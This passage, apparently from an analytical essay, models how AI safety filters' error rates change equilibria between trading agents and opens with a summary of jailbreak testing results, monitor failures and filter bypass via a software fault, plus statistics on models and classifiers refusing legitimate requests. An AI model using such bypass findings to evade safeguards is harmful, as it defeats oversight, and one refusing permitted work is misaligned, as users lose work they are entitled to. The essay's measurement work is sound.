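Random sampling doesn't help much either. If one request in 10,000 is prohibited, a sample of 5,000 conversations with one request each contains 0.5 prohibited requests on average. Such a sample gives a rough estimate of α but almost no information about d. Collecting 200 prohibited requests would take about two million conversations, and somebody would have to label them correctly without relying on the filter under test.

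Researchers therefore write attacks themselves or pay others to, and the result depends on which attacks they use. Sharma and colleagues assembled 5,681 machine-generated jailbreak attempts of kinds that were not in the classifiers' training data. The model alone refused 14 percent of them. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95 percent, so fewer than 5 percent succeeded. On a sample of prompts written by human testers, 0.5 percent of attacks succeeded against the system with prototype classifiers. The second test was easier to pass. The researchers had removed from the first set any attempt that failed on a model without safety training, but that model gave harmful answers to only about 16 percent of the prompts in the second set.

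Testers deliberately searching for weaknesses in the final system of Cunningham and colleagues found one serious attack in roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. An attack counted as serious if it extracted substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions. The result is 0.005 serious attacks per thousand attempts, but this is not a missed-block rate, because it excludes smaller successes and because a working technique, once found, may succeed nearly every time.

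The testers' skill matters as well. In the paid testing programme for one of the intermediate designs, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all the target questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort. Results for Fable 5 were also mixed, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. One outside partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests, some of them with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

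Software faults and output limits can cause misses that don't reflect the classifier's judgement. In tests of the prototype, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Leong limited three reasoning models used as safety monitors to 16 tokens of output, and none returned a valid score for any of 100 inputs because hidden reasoning had used up the allowance. If the surrounding software reads an empty reply as a default score, the failure can look like a normal verdict.

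A game between agents needs at least two values of d, one for an agent that makes a prohibited offer without setting out to and one for an agent that tries to get past the filter. Most published tests concern attackers seeking help with weapons or hacking. None measures how often a filter catches a misleading statement from one firm to another, so the value of 0.7 in the earlier payoff table remains an assumption.

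### The main figures

The rows marked "company" come from Anthropic or its researchers. A rate for "all flags" or "all fallbacks" includes correct blocks.

| Measurement | Content | Rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added refusals, per conversation | Random Claude.ai traffic | 0.38% | January 2025 | Sharma and colleagues (company) |
| Added blocks | Everyday chemistry conversations | 3.4% | January 2025 | Sharma and colleagues (company) |
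| False blocks | MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% | January 2025 | Sharma and colleagues (company) |
| False blocks | GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% | January 2025 | Sharma and colleagues (company) |
| Successful attacks | Machine-generated jailbreaks | under 5% | January 2025 | Sharma and colleagues (company) |
| All flags, per query | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% | December 2025 | Cunningham and colleagues (company) |
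| Serious attacks found, per thousand attempts | Weapons questions | 0.005 | January 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues (company) |
| Refusals by models | Legitimate cyber-defence requests | 12.2% (0% to 43.8% by task) | March 2026 | Campbell |
| All fallbacks, per session | Fable 5, all subjects | under 5% | June 2026 | Anthropic (company) |
| All fallbacks, per task | Fable 5, Intelligence Index | about 8% | 2026, before launch | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
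| Blocks of one reported technique | Fable 5, cybersecurity | over 99% | June 2026 | Anthropic (company) |
| Change in all fallbacks | Fable 5, biology | down about 85% | August 2026 | Anthropic (company) |
| False blocks, default and maximum security | 50 legitimate agent actions | 0% and 36% | 2026 | Fokou |
| Missed blocks, default and maximum security | 280 attacks through agent actions | 1.1% and 0% | 2026 | Fokou |
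| False blocks | Claude Code, real traffic | 0.4% | 2026 | Anthropic (company) |
| Missed blocks | Claude Code, overreaching commands | 17% | 2026 | Anthropic (company) |

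## Equilibria when agents meet once

A false-block rate of 4 percent can be harmless in one game and very damaging in another. The three calculations below find the point at which a filter changes what an agent should choose. The agents meet once, so neither can punish or forgive the other later. They know the filters' error rates and maximize their average payoffs, and their filters err independently. The results are calculated from assumed payoffs, not measured.

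### A joint scheme that needs everyone

In the stag hunt, joining the delivery scheme earns a firm 4 if the other firm joins and 0 if it doesn't, while using its own lorries always earns 3. Suppose that a firm falls back on its own lorries if the filter stops its acceptance, so a blocked stag becomes hare. If both firms choose stag, each one's choice takes effect with probability 1 − α, and a firm's expected payoff is

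(1 − α) × 4(1 − α) + α × 3.

Choosing hare earns 3, so joint stag is an equilibrium only if 4(1 − α)² + 3α ≥ 3. Subtracting 3α from both sides and dividing by 1 − α gives 4(1 − α) ≥ 3, which means α can be at most 25 percent.

A firm's own false blocks do not affect this condition, because a firm whose stag move is blocked earns 3, the same as if it had played hare. If the firms have different filters, each needs to consider only the other's. A buyer with a perfect filter should still stay out of the scheme if the wholesaler's filter blocks 30 percent of acceptances.

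The limit depends on the replacement action. If a blocked firm has already given up its lorries and earns 0, the condition must also include the chance that the firm itself is blocked. The condition becomes 4(1 − α)² ≥ 3, which lowers the limit to 13.4 percent.

Larger groups tolerate much less noise. If ten firms must all join, a firm whose acceptance gets through also needs the other nine acceptances to get through. The condition is 4(1 − α)⁹ ≥ 3, so α can't exceed about 3.1 percent. If the scheme can run with one firm missing, the limit rises to 10.7 percent.

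| Firms in the scheme | Highest α if all must join | Highest α if one may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | – |
| 3 | 13.4% | 50% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 10.7% |
| 100 | 0.29% | 0.97% |

Some measured rates are above these limits. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared guards for agents that act through a physical or simulated body. When the guards checked the agent's plans, the false-positive rate was 18.39 percent for Llama Guard and 26.76 percent for EMBGuard. If the same rates applied to acceptances, two firms could sustain joint stag with Llama Guard but not with EMBGuard, and ten firms could not sustain it with either. EMBGuard's rate fell to 18.12 percent when it was also given the agent's camera view, but it then let more attacks through. Even the 0.4 percent rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code is too high for a scheme that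 needs all of 100 agents to take part.

Language models can reach the good equilibrium when nothing interferes with their actions. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of a small open-weight model played a stag hunt that required all ten to join. The group coordinated on stag almost regardless of how much each agent could see of the others' past moves. However, the agents played 20 rounds, so they had chances to adjust that they would not have had if they met only once.

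Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, did interfere with the actions. In their main setting, five agents played a repeated stag hunt in which at least three had to choose stag for the group to succeed. The software reversed every choice made by some of the agents, without telling anyone. The group succeeded in 97.2 percent of rounds with one agent reversed and in 12.3 percent with four reversed. In the latter case, the agents' original choices would have succeeded in 77.8 percent of rounds.

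Most of that collapse therefore came from the reversals themselves, because the agents often chose stag but a different action was executed. With four agents reversed, five choices of stag produce only one executed stag, so an agent that knew about the reversals would do better to choose differently. A filter differs from this set-up because it blocks only some choices, usually in one direction. The experiment still shows that agents that don't know the error rate may keep choosing stag after it has stopped benefiting them, which the calculation above rules out by assumption.

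### Deterring defection

A filter can also make cooperation more attractive by interfering with defection. Suppose each firm has promised the other a shipment and must either release it (cooperate) or hold it back (defect). If both release, each earns 3, and if neither does, each earns 1. If only one releases, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. The filter reverses any instruction it judges improper, turning a chosen release into a hold with probability α and a chosen hold into a release with probability d. Each reversal costs the firm k, perhaps as a review fee.

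Let q be the probability that the partner's executed action is a release. Releasing earns 3q on average, and holding earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is 1 + q more.

A firm that chooses to release ends up holding with probability α, and a firm that chooses to hold does so with probability 1 − d. Choosing to hold therefore raises the chance of actually holding by 1 − α − d, which is worth (1 − α − d)(1 + q). It also raises the chance of a reversal by d − α, at an expected cost of k(d − α). Cooperation is the better choice when

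k(d − α) > (1 − α − d)(1 + q).

If α is 10 percent and d is 70 percent, a partner that chooses to release does so 90 percent of the time, and k must exceed 0.63. If k is 1, releasing is better whatever the partner does.

If reversals cost nothing, the left side is zero, and cooperation is better only if d is greater than 1 − α. Even then, the firm would still rather hold than release. Suppose α is 10 percent and d is 95 percent. A firm that chooses to hold ends up holding 5 percent of the time, while one that chooses to release ends up holding 10 percent of the time because of false blocks. The firm should therefore choose to release, since that makes it more likely to hold. If d is less than 1 − α, defection remains dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the partner does.

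False blocks weaken deterrence because a firm that expects a penalty for cooperating has less to lose by defecting. The effect is easiest to see if the filter lets every action through and only charges k for those it flags. The gain from defecting is then the full 1 + q, and cooperation is better when k(d − α) > 1 + q. With q at 1, α at 10 percent and d at 70 percent, k must exceed 3.33. Either raising α to 30 percent or lowering d to 50 percent increases that threshold to 5.

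Economists who study crime use the same formula. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, consider a person who would gain g from a crime and faces a fine of f if convicted. Courts convict the innocent with probability ε₁ and acquit the guilty with probability ε₂. A person who cares only about average payoffs stays honest if f(1 − ε₁ − ε₂) > g. Since ε₁ corresponds to α and ε₂ to 1 − d, the bracket equals d − α. Rizzolli and Stanca credit Png (1986) with the result that both errors weaken deterrence equally.

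This equality fails for people who dislike risk. An innocent person has not gained g and is therefore poorer, so the same fine hurts them more. This makes wrongful convictions the more damaging error. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this in a laboratory experiment where participants could steal from one another under different error probabilities. Both errors increased theft, but wrongful punishment increased it more. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the expected utility gain from stealing constant, so they found no sign of a separate aversion to unjust punishment. It is not known whether AI agents respond like these participants.

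The equality also fails for a filter that reverses actions, because a false block then gives the firm the higher payoff from holding. Raising α weakens the incentive to cooperate only if k is greater than 1 + q. When k is 4, q is 1, α is 10 percent and d is 70 percent, choosing to release is worth 2.0 more than choosing to hold. Raising α to 30 percent reduces this advantage to 1.6, and lowering d to 50 percent instead reduces it to 0.8.

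A stricter filter can therefore deter less. In Fokou's tests of an action filter, the maximum-security setting stopped a few more attacks but many more legitimate actions, so d − α fell from 98.9 to 64 percentage points. If those rates applied to a filter that only imposes a penalty, and q were 1, the required penalty would rise from about 2.0 to 3.1.

Some false blocks have no effect on deterrence. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, distinguishes mistakes about what a person did from mistakes about who did it. A driver may be fined for someone else's speeding whether or not he speeds himself, so that risk doesn't affect his choice. Similarly, if a filter flags 10 percent of offers because they contain the words "ammonium nitrate", and does so equally for truthful and misleading offers, the honest firm is worse off but has no new reason to lie.

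Lando also explains that the standard result depends on people having only two choices. A driver who fears an inaccurate speed camera can drive well below the limit, or not drive at all. An agent may likewise be able to word its offers too cautiously or stop buying fertiliser. False blocks could then produce too much caution, which the two-choice formula can't represent.

### Prices when a quote may not arrive

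Suppose two wholesalers each send the garden-centre chain one price for a tonne of fertiliser, which costs them $300. The chain will pay up to $500 and buys from whichever wholesaler quotes less. If both quotes always arrive, each wholesaler can win the sale by slightly undercutting any rival price above $300, so the only equilibrium price is $300 and neither makes a profit.

Now suppose a filter stops each quote with probability α, and neither wholesaler knows when it quotes whether the other's quote will arrive. Quoting $300 no longer makes sense, because a wholesaler asking $500 makes $200 whenever only its own quote arrives. The two can't settle on another fixed price either, since each would gain by going a dollar lower. Once prices are near cost, a wholesaler does better to ask $500 than to undercut, but its rival would then raise its own price to just below $500.

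*Bertrand Competition Under Uncertainty* (Janssen and Rasmusen, 2002) solves this problem for firms that may be inactive for any reason. In equilibrium, each firm picks its price at random from a range, with probabilities that leave its rival indifferent among all the prices in that range.

To find the probabilities, let m be the margin over cost, v the largest possible margin ($200 here), and F(m) the probability that the rival has chosen a margin below m. A quote that arrives wins if the rival's was stopped or was higher, so its expected profit is

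m × [α + (1 − α)(1 − F(m))].

At the top of the range, a quote wins only if the rival's was stopped, and it earns αv. Every other margin in the range must earn the same, which gives

F(m) = (1 − αv/m) / (1 − α), for margins between αv and v.

With α at 10 percent, the wholesalers quote between $320 and $500, and half of their quotes are below about $336. If it arrives, a quote of $320 always wins, for a profit of $20. Of the quotes that arrive, those of $350 win 40 percent of the time and make $50 when they win, and those of $500 win 10 percent of the time and make $200 when they win. All three prices therefore earn $20 on average. As in the stag hunt, a wholesaler's own blocks don't affect its choice of price, because a blocked quote earns nothing at any price.

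Before anyone knows which quotes will arrive, each wholesaler expects a profit of 0.9 × $20 = $18, or $36 for the two together. The filter stops both quotes 1 percent of the time, which wastes $2 of value on average. The buyer is therefore $38 worse off than without the filter, with $36 of that going to the wholesalers. Their combined profit, 2α(1 − α)v, rises with α until α reaches one half, so two sellers could gain from a filter that sometimes wrongly blocks each one's quotes.

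Adding a third wholesaler removes most of this profit. A $500 quote now wins only if the filter stops both rivals' quotes, so a quote that arrives earns $2 on average, and the three wholesalers' combined expected profit is $5.40. Janssen and Rasmusen note that a sharp fall in profit as the number of firms rises also fits evidence from real markets.

Letting sellers see each other's quotes and revise them doesn't help the buyer on average, and it exposes the buyer to more risk. With both sellers present, the price falls to $300, but a seller that can see it has no competition charges $500. With α at 10 percent, exactly one seller gets through 18 percent of the time, so the sellers' combined profit again averages $36.

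### What small noise removes

The stag hunt and the pricing game respond very differently to rare blocks. Avramopoulos (2016) points out in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* that both pure equilibria of the stag hunt (those in which nobody randomises) are strict, meaning that a player that is alone in changing its action ends up worse off. A small enough α changes the averaged payoffs too little to reverse that loss. Joint stag survives up to the limits in the table above, and joint hare survives any α if the filter can stop only stag. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is also strict, so a cheap and inaccurate filter leaves it in place.

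This stability also means that agents don't need to know α exactly. *Playing through a noisy channel (and knowing it)* (2020) studies games in which an error can replace the move a player chose. If every position has a single best move, sufficiently small changes to the error probabilities leave all the best moves the same. If two firms estimate α at 2 percent when it is really 4, both should still join the scheme, but ten firms making the same mistake would join when they should have stayed out.

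The price of $300 lacks this protection. A wholesaler quoting $300 makes no profit, so it loses nothing by raising its price while its rival stays at $300. If there is any chance that the rival's quote will fail, the higher price is more profitable. The old equilibrium therefore disappears, but for very small α the new one is almost the same. If α is 0.1 percent, half of all quotes are within 40 cents of cost.

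The change can be abrupt when sellers take turns. In their 1998 working paper, Janssen and Rasmusen also let sellers quote publicly, one after another. If the second wholesaler's quote always arrives, it can match or beat any price the first one names. The first wholesaler then earns nothing at any price, so any price from $300 to $500 can be an equilibrium. If the second quote may fail, the first wholesaler's price affects its profit only when that happens, so it should ask $500. The second wholesaler then asks $500 too and gets the sale if the buyer favours the later of two equal quotes. The only equilibrium price is $500, even with a tiny α.

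Noise that only blocks actions leaves some bad equilibria in place. Suppose a profitable deal needs confirmation from both agents. If neither ever confirms, neither can gain by confirming alone, so the deadlock is an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) shows that small trembles remove the deadlock in a similar game. Once the other agent might confirm by mistake, an agent that confirms has a chance of earning something and cannot lose anything. A filter never confirms by mistake, so the deadlock survives, as the wholesaler's threat does in the discount example.

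The pricing equilibrium fails because the rival's silence makes a different price profitable. In the deadlock, both agents are already silent, so further silence has no effect.

### When noise favours the safer equilibrium

Below the limits on α, both equilibria of the stag hunt remain, but blocks make choosing stag riskier. To choose stag, a firm must believe the other will too with probability at least 0.75/(1 − α). This threshold is 75 percent without a filter, 83 percent when α is 10 percent, and 100 percent at the 25 percent limit.

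Hare was already risk-dominant in this game, meaning it is the better choice against a partner equally likely to choose stag or hare. Blocks can also make hare risk-dominant in games where it wasn't. If joint stag has a payoff of 7 instead of 4, stag is risk-dominant without a filter, but hare becomes risk-dominant once α exceeds 14.3 percent. Joint stag remains an equilibrium until α reaches 57 percent, so between these values the firms could still both choose stag, but a firm with no idea what its partner will do should choose hare.

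Simulated agents that settle on stag seem more vulnerable to a partner's errors. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), less risk-averse learning agents settled on stag and earned team returns of nearly 60, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. When the researchers disturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag players lost a large share of their returns and the hare players kept most of theirs. These losses are relative to each team's original returns, so they don't make hare the better choice. A team that fell from 60 to 30 would still earn more than one that stayed at 20.

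In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, rare errors favour the risk-dominant action over many rounds of learning. Noise can also select an equilibrium in a game played once. In *Noisy Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Carlsson and Ganslandt (1997) add a small error to each player's chosen effort. As the error shrinks, only one equilibrium of the original game remains, and that equilibrium matches the results of earlier experiments with people.

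A variant of the delivery scheme shows how this can happen. Ten firms each commit some lorry-hours, and the smallest commitment determines the size of the scheme. Each hour a firm commits costs it 1, and each hour in the smallest commitment earns every firm 4. Without noise, it is an equilibrium for all ten firms to commit the same number of hours, whatever that number is. A firm that commits more than the others wastes the extra hours, and a firm that commits less saves 1 but loses 4 for each hour it holds back.

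Now suppose that each commitment comes out slightly higher or lower than intended. If all ten firms aim for the same number, each firm has a one in ten chance of making the smallest commitment. An extra hour therefore earns a firm 0.4 on average and costs 1, so all the firms cut back until they reach the minimum. With only three firms, an extra hour earns 1.33, so they raise their commitments to the maximum. The noise therefore selects the low equilibrium with ten firms and the high one with three.

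A filter that cancels a commitment doesn't select among the levels in this way. Suppose a blocked firm commits no hours and pays nothing. If the other nine firms all aim for the same number of hours, a firm gains nothing by offering more. Offering an hour less saves 1 but loses 4(1 − α)⁹ on average, so every level remains an equilibrium until α exceeds about 14.3 percent. Above that, the only equilibrium is for every firm to commit nothing.

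Results based on human mistakes may not carry over to filters, which are no less likely to interfere with a message when doing so lowers the agent's payoff more. *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* found that 96 percent of participants' decisions were best replies to the current situation, and that the remaining deviations were less frequent when they lowered the participant's payoff more.

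Another result from Kuhle shows that noise can also favour the riskier equilibrium. In his version of the stag hunt, each player prepares an action, imperfectly observes the other's preparations, and then goes ahead or calls for a fresh start, which takes time. Suppose both players normally hunt hare, but one occasionally prepares for stag by mistake and goes ahead. The other player can prepare for stag every time and call for a fresh start until it sees that mistake. If the observations are accurate enough and delay does little enough harm, waiting is better than settling for hare, and in the limit every equilibrium leads to joint stag.

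Waiting is worthwhile only if delay reduces the value of the deal very little. With the payoffs of 4 and 3 used above, perfectly accurate scouting and one mistake in a hundred attempts, each restart must reduce that value by less than about 0.34 percent. Either player must also be able to stop the other from going ahead. If players can force execution without losing any payoff, all the original equilibria return.

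Kuhle's argument depends on mistakes that turn hare into stag. If a filter only turns stag into hare, a player's partner would never play stag by accident.

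## Cooperation in repeated interaction when actions are sometimes blocked

Firms that trade every month can support cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating with a partner that cheats, but a filter sometimes triggers this punishment when neither firm has cheated. In the earlier example, two firms promised each other delivery schedules. Here, a filter turns sending (cooperating, C) into withholding (defecting, D) with probability α, but never the reverse. As before, each firm gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0.

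The calculations below use an α of 5 percent unless otherwise stated and treat blocks as independent. A rate of 5 percent is far above the measured averages for ordinary traffic, but not far from the rate for everyday chemistry conversations.

The harshest threat is permanent defection after a single defection, which game theorists call grim trigger. It still deters cheating when a filter interferes. Write s for 1 − α, the chance that a schedule gets through, and δ for the probability that there will be another round. Compared with the 1 a round that both firms earn once cooperation has ended, a round in which both try to cooperate is worth an extra s(3 − s) to each, and cooperation survives that round with probability s². The whole relationship is therefore worth an extra s(3 − s)/(1 − δs²). Cheating is worth an extra 4s, once. Cooperating is the better choice if

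δ ≥ (1 + s)/(4s²).

With α at 5 percent, δ must be at least 0.54 (about 1.2 further rounds on average), compared with 0.5 (one further round) without a filter. The filter hardly changes the firms' incentives, but it makes their cooperation short-lived, because the first false block comes after about ten months on average and neither firm sends anything from then on.

### Four responses to one false block

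Milder strategies punish less, and they differ in how they recover from a mistake.

- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies what the other player did in the previous round.
- Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that it answers a defection with cooperation with some probability g.
- Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who is in the wrong. A player that defects against a partner in good standing falls into bad standing, and regains good standing by cooperating. The strategy defects only if it is in good standing itself and its partner is not.
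- Win-stay-lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last action after a high payoff (3 or 5) and switches after a low one (0 or 1). This amounts to cooperating whenever both players did the same thing in the previous round.

Suppose both firms use the same strategy, the filter blocks the buyer's schedule in month 1, the buyer learns of this, and no further blocks occur. Each cell shows the actions that took effect, with the buyer's first. In the generous case, the wholesaler retaliates once before the buyer forgives.

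| Strategy | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Generous tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

The tit-for-tat firms take turns punishing each other for the previous punishment. Each averages 2.5 a month instead of 3, and the cycle continues unless another error breaks it.

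Generous firms stop retaliating when one of them forgives a defection. If g is one third, they retaliate twice on average before that happens. Contrite firms retaliate exactly once. The buyer knows that its schedule never arrived, so it accepts the wholesaler's withholding as deserved and sends its next schedule anyway. Each firm earns 5 instead of 6 over the two bad months.

Win-stay-lose-shift is equally quick, but the wholesaler bears the whole loss. The buyer did well in month 1, so it repeats the defection that the filter caused, while the wholesaler did badly and switches to defection. Both earn 1 in month 2, so both return to cooperation in month 3. Over the first two months the buyer earns 6, as much as if nothing had gone wrong, and the wholesaler earns 1.

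### Why one-way errors are worse for tit-for-tat

A second false block during the alternation does much more damage than the first. In each of those months, only one firm intends to send its schedule. If the filter blocks that schedule, both firms have defected, each copies the other's defection, and neither ever sends a schedule again.

The average time until this happens follows from treating the pair's cooperation as two separate chains. The buyer's action in month 1 determines what the wholesaler intends in month 2, which determines what the buyer intends in month 3, and so on. The other chain starts with the wholesaler. The filter breaks each chain with probability α every month, and a broken chain stays broken, because a tit-for-tat player answers a defection with a defection and the filter never reverses one. Each chain lasts 1/α months on average, or 20 months at α = 5 percent. Permanent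 mutual defection begins when the second chain breaks, which takes

2/α − 1/(2α − α²) = (3 − 2α)/(α(2 − α))

months on average. At α = 5 percent this is 29.7.

| α | Average months until permanent mutual defection |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 375 |
| 1% | 150 |
| 5% | 30 |
| 10% | 15 |

Short relationships usually end before both chains break. At a 5 percent block rate, the chance that both break within ten months is about 16 percent. But two agents that exchange messages every few seconds would reach 30 rounds within minutes.

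Most of the literature on noisy repeated games assumes two-way errors, so an error can also restore a broken chain. In the long run each chain is intact half the time, so the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four outcomes and each player averages 2.25. The error rate affects only how quickly the players reach this pattern. With one-way errors, each player's long-run average is 1, however small α is.

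*Factors of influence in prisoner's dilemma task*, a review of psychological and medical experiments, lists tit-for-tat's inability to reverse an established mutual defection as a main weakness. Under two-way noise, accidental cooperation eventually reverses it. A filter never causes accidental cooperation, so the players' strategies have to supply the cooperation instead. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates after mutual defection, and generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates at random after the other player defects.

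### How generous to be

More forgiveness shortens cycles of retaliation but also reduces the penalty for defecting, and the second effect limits how large g can be. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone.

A patient player facing a generous partner could defect once and then go back to cooperating. It gains T − R immediately. In the next round its partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs the player R − S. For this not to pay, (1 − g)(R − S) must be at least T − R. The player could also defect every time. Its partner would then cooperate with probability g, so the player would average gT + (1 − g)P, and this must not exceed R. Both conditions hold as long as g is no greater than

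min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first expression is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2, so the greatest safe generosity is one third. The derivation assumes that errors are very rare, but if the first calculation is repeated with a filter that blocks 5 percent of schedules, the limit falls only to about 0.327.

Generosity almost completely repairs the damage from one-way errors. With g at one third, each firm's schedule arrives in a share

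g(1 − α)/(α + g(1 − α))

of the months, which is 86 percent at α = 5 percent, and each firm averages 2.85. Even firms that forgive only one defection in ten average 2.54, compared with 1 for strict tit-for-tat. The price of forgiving more is that a firm that never sends a schedule earns 2.27 a month from a partner that forgives a third of the time, but 1.38 from one that forgives a tenth of the time.

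### Contrition depends on knowing about the block

Contrite tit-for-tat does better still, with an average of 2.90, and gives nothing away to a permanent defector. But it works only if the agent that the filter blocked finds out. If the block is silent, the buyer believes that it sent its schedule and is in good standing, and the two firms' records diverge:

| Month | What took effect | According to the buyer | According to the wholesaler |
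|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | Both cooperated | The buyer defected without cause |
| 2 | C, D | The wholesaler defected without cause | Withholding was justified |
| 3 | D, C | Withholding was justified | The buyer defected without cause |
| 4 | C, D | The wholesaler defected without cause | Withholding was justified |

Each firm believes it is only punishing the other's offence. The actions and the long-run outcome are the same as under tit-for-tat. If a second block occurs during the alternation, each firm becomes convinced that the other is in bad standing, and both withhold permanently, after the same 30 months on average.

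Contrition works even if the wholesaler doesn't know about the filter, because the wholesaler judges the buyer by what arrived and the buyer makes amends for that. It also works against a wholesaler that plays ordinary tit-for-tat, since the buyer ends the cycle by not answering the retaliation. An agent such as Claude Code learns of each denial, so it has the information it needs to use contrition.

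The buyer's amends must also get through the filter. If the classifier blocks the same text every time, a contrite buyer that sends its usual schedule each month stays in bad standing. It would have to reword the schedule or ask a person to send it.

Another strategy repairs its own mistakes but takes longer. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes a player that normally follows tit-for-tat but switches to its opposite after defecting by mistake. If its partner uses the same strategy, the moves from the mistake onward are (D, C), (D, D), (C, D), and then mutual cooperation. With the firms' payoffs, each player loses 3 in total, compared with 1 under contrition. Like contrition, this strategy requires the player to know what it actually did.

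Win-stay-lose-shift depends much less on this knowledge. If the block is silent, the buyer believes both firms cooperated, so in month 2 it sends its next schedule while the wholesaler withholds. In month 3 the buyer switches to defecting and the wholesaler repeats its profitable defection, so both earn 1. Both return to cooperation in month 4, one month later than if the buyer had known about the block.

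The table gives long-run average payoffs at α = 5 percent, calculated from the rules above. The last column assumes the firm using the strategy learns when its own actions are blocked.

| Strategy used by both firms | Each learns of its own blocks | Silent blocks | Earned by a firm that always withholds against this strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 2.85 | 2.85 | 2.27 |
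| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 2.78 | 2.75 | 2.95 |

The last row shows the weakness of win-stay-lose-shift, which tries cooperation again after every mutual defection. A firm that always withholds can therefore exploit it about every other month, and earns more than a firm that cooperates with it. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* summarises theoretical work which finds that the strategy is evolutionarily stable if cooperation is valuable enough relative to its cost and errors are rare enough. The firms' payoffs are on the boundary, since alternating between 5 and 1 averages exactly 3, and any filter error favours defection.

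That stability result also requires the players to move at the same time. When they take turns, as bargaining agents usually do, the same paper finds that every stable cooperative strategy with a one-round memory must randomise, cooperating after mutual defection with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate. Some deliberate generosity, adjusted to α, may therefore be hard to avoid in a negotiation.

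In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov when players make random errors in carrying out their choices. They used tournaments, theoretical analysis and simulations of changing populations. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation faster and without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov was not robust.

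These rankings fit the payoffs in the table above if agents learn when their own actions are blocked. An agent trading today probably meets many counterparties whose developers never considered filter errors, and Wu and Axelrod's findings favour generosity in that case. If agents are not told when their own actions are blocked, there is no case for contrition.

### How people handle errors

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory at Harvard. Each round had a 7 in 8 chance of being followed by another. In the main treatments, the software reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and players learned when their own choice had been reversed but not when their partner's had. A firm creates the same asymmetry if its software reports each block only to the blocked agent. In the experiment, however,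 errors could turn defection into cooperation as well as cooperation into defection, and everyone knew the error rate.

Cooperating meant paying a cost to give the partner a larger benefit, and the researchers varied the ratio of benefit to cost between 1.5 and 4. At 1.5, defecting every time is the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32 percent of the time. At the higher ratios, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, they cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones.

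For the ratio of 4, the researchers also ran the game with fewer errors. Overall cooperation was 78 percent with no errors, 82 percent with an error rate of 1/16 (about 6 percent) and 59 percent with a rate of 1/8. Errors at the 1/16 rate therefore did no visible harm to cooperation, but it fell substantially when the rate doubled.

People seem to have protected their cooperation mainly by being slow to punish. In the noisy treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. They were also somewhat more willing to try cooperating again after cooperation had broken down, doing so in 18 to 33 percent of such rounds, compared with 6 to 28 percent without errors.

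Relatively few players used tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift, although the researchers had chosen the payoffs in the treatment with a ratio of 4 so that win-stay-lose-shift would be an equilibrium. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two defections in a row before punishing once or twice, or were versions of grim trigger that tolerated one or two defections first. These strategies require remembering more than the last round, which 65 percent of players did with noise and 28 percent did without it. No strategy accounted for more than 30 percent of players in any treatment, and a substantial number of players always defected.

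The first of these lenient strategies, tit-for-two-tats, sustains cooperation for a long time under a one-way filter. It defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row, so a single false block affects only the month in which it occurs. With α at 5 percent, two such players reach permanent mutual defection after about 33,000 rounds on average, compared with 30 for tit-for-tat, because cooperation usually ends only after four false blocks close together.

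The figure of 33,000 depends on the blocks being independent. If one phrase in a firm's standard schedule triggers the classifier, two blocks in a row are almost as likely as one, and the extra patience helps very little. Tit-for-two-tats can also be exploited. A firm that withholds every second schedule against it averages 4 a month and is never punished, even if it doesn't blame a filter.

### Language models in noisy games

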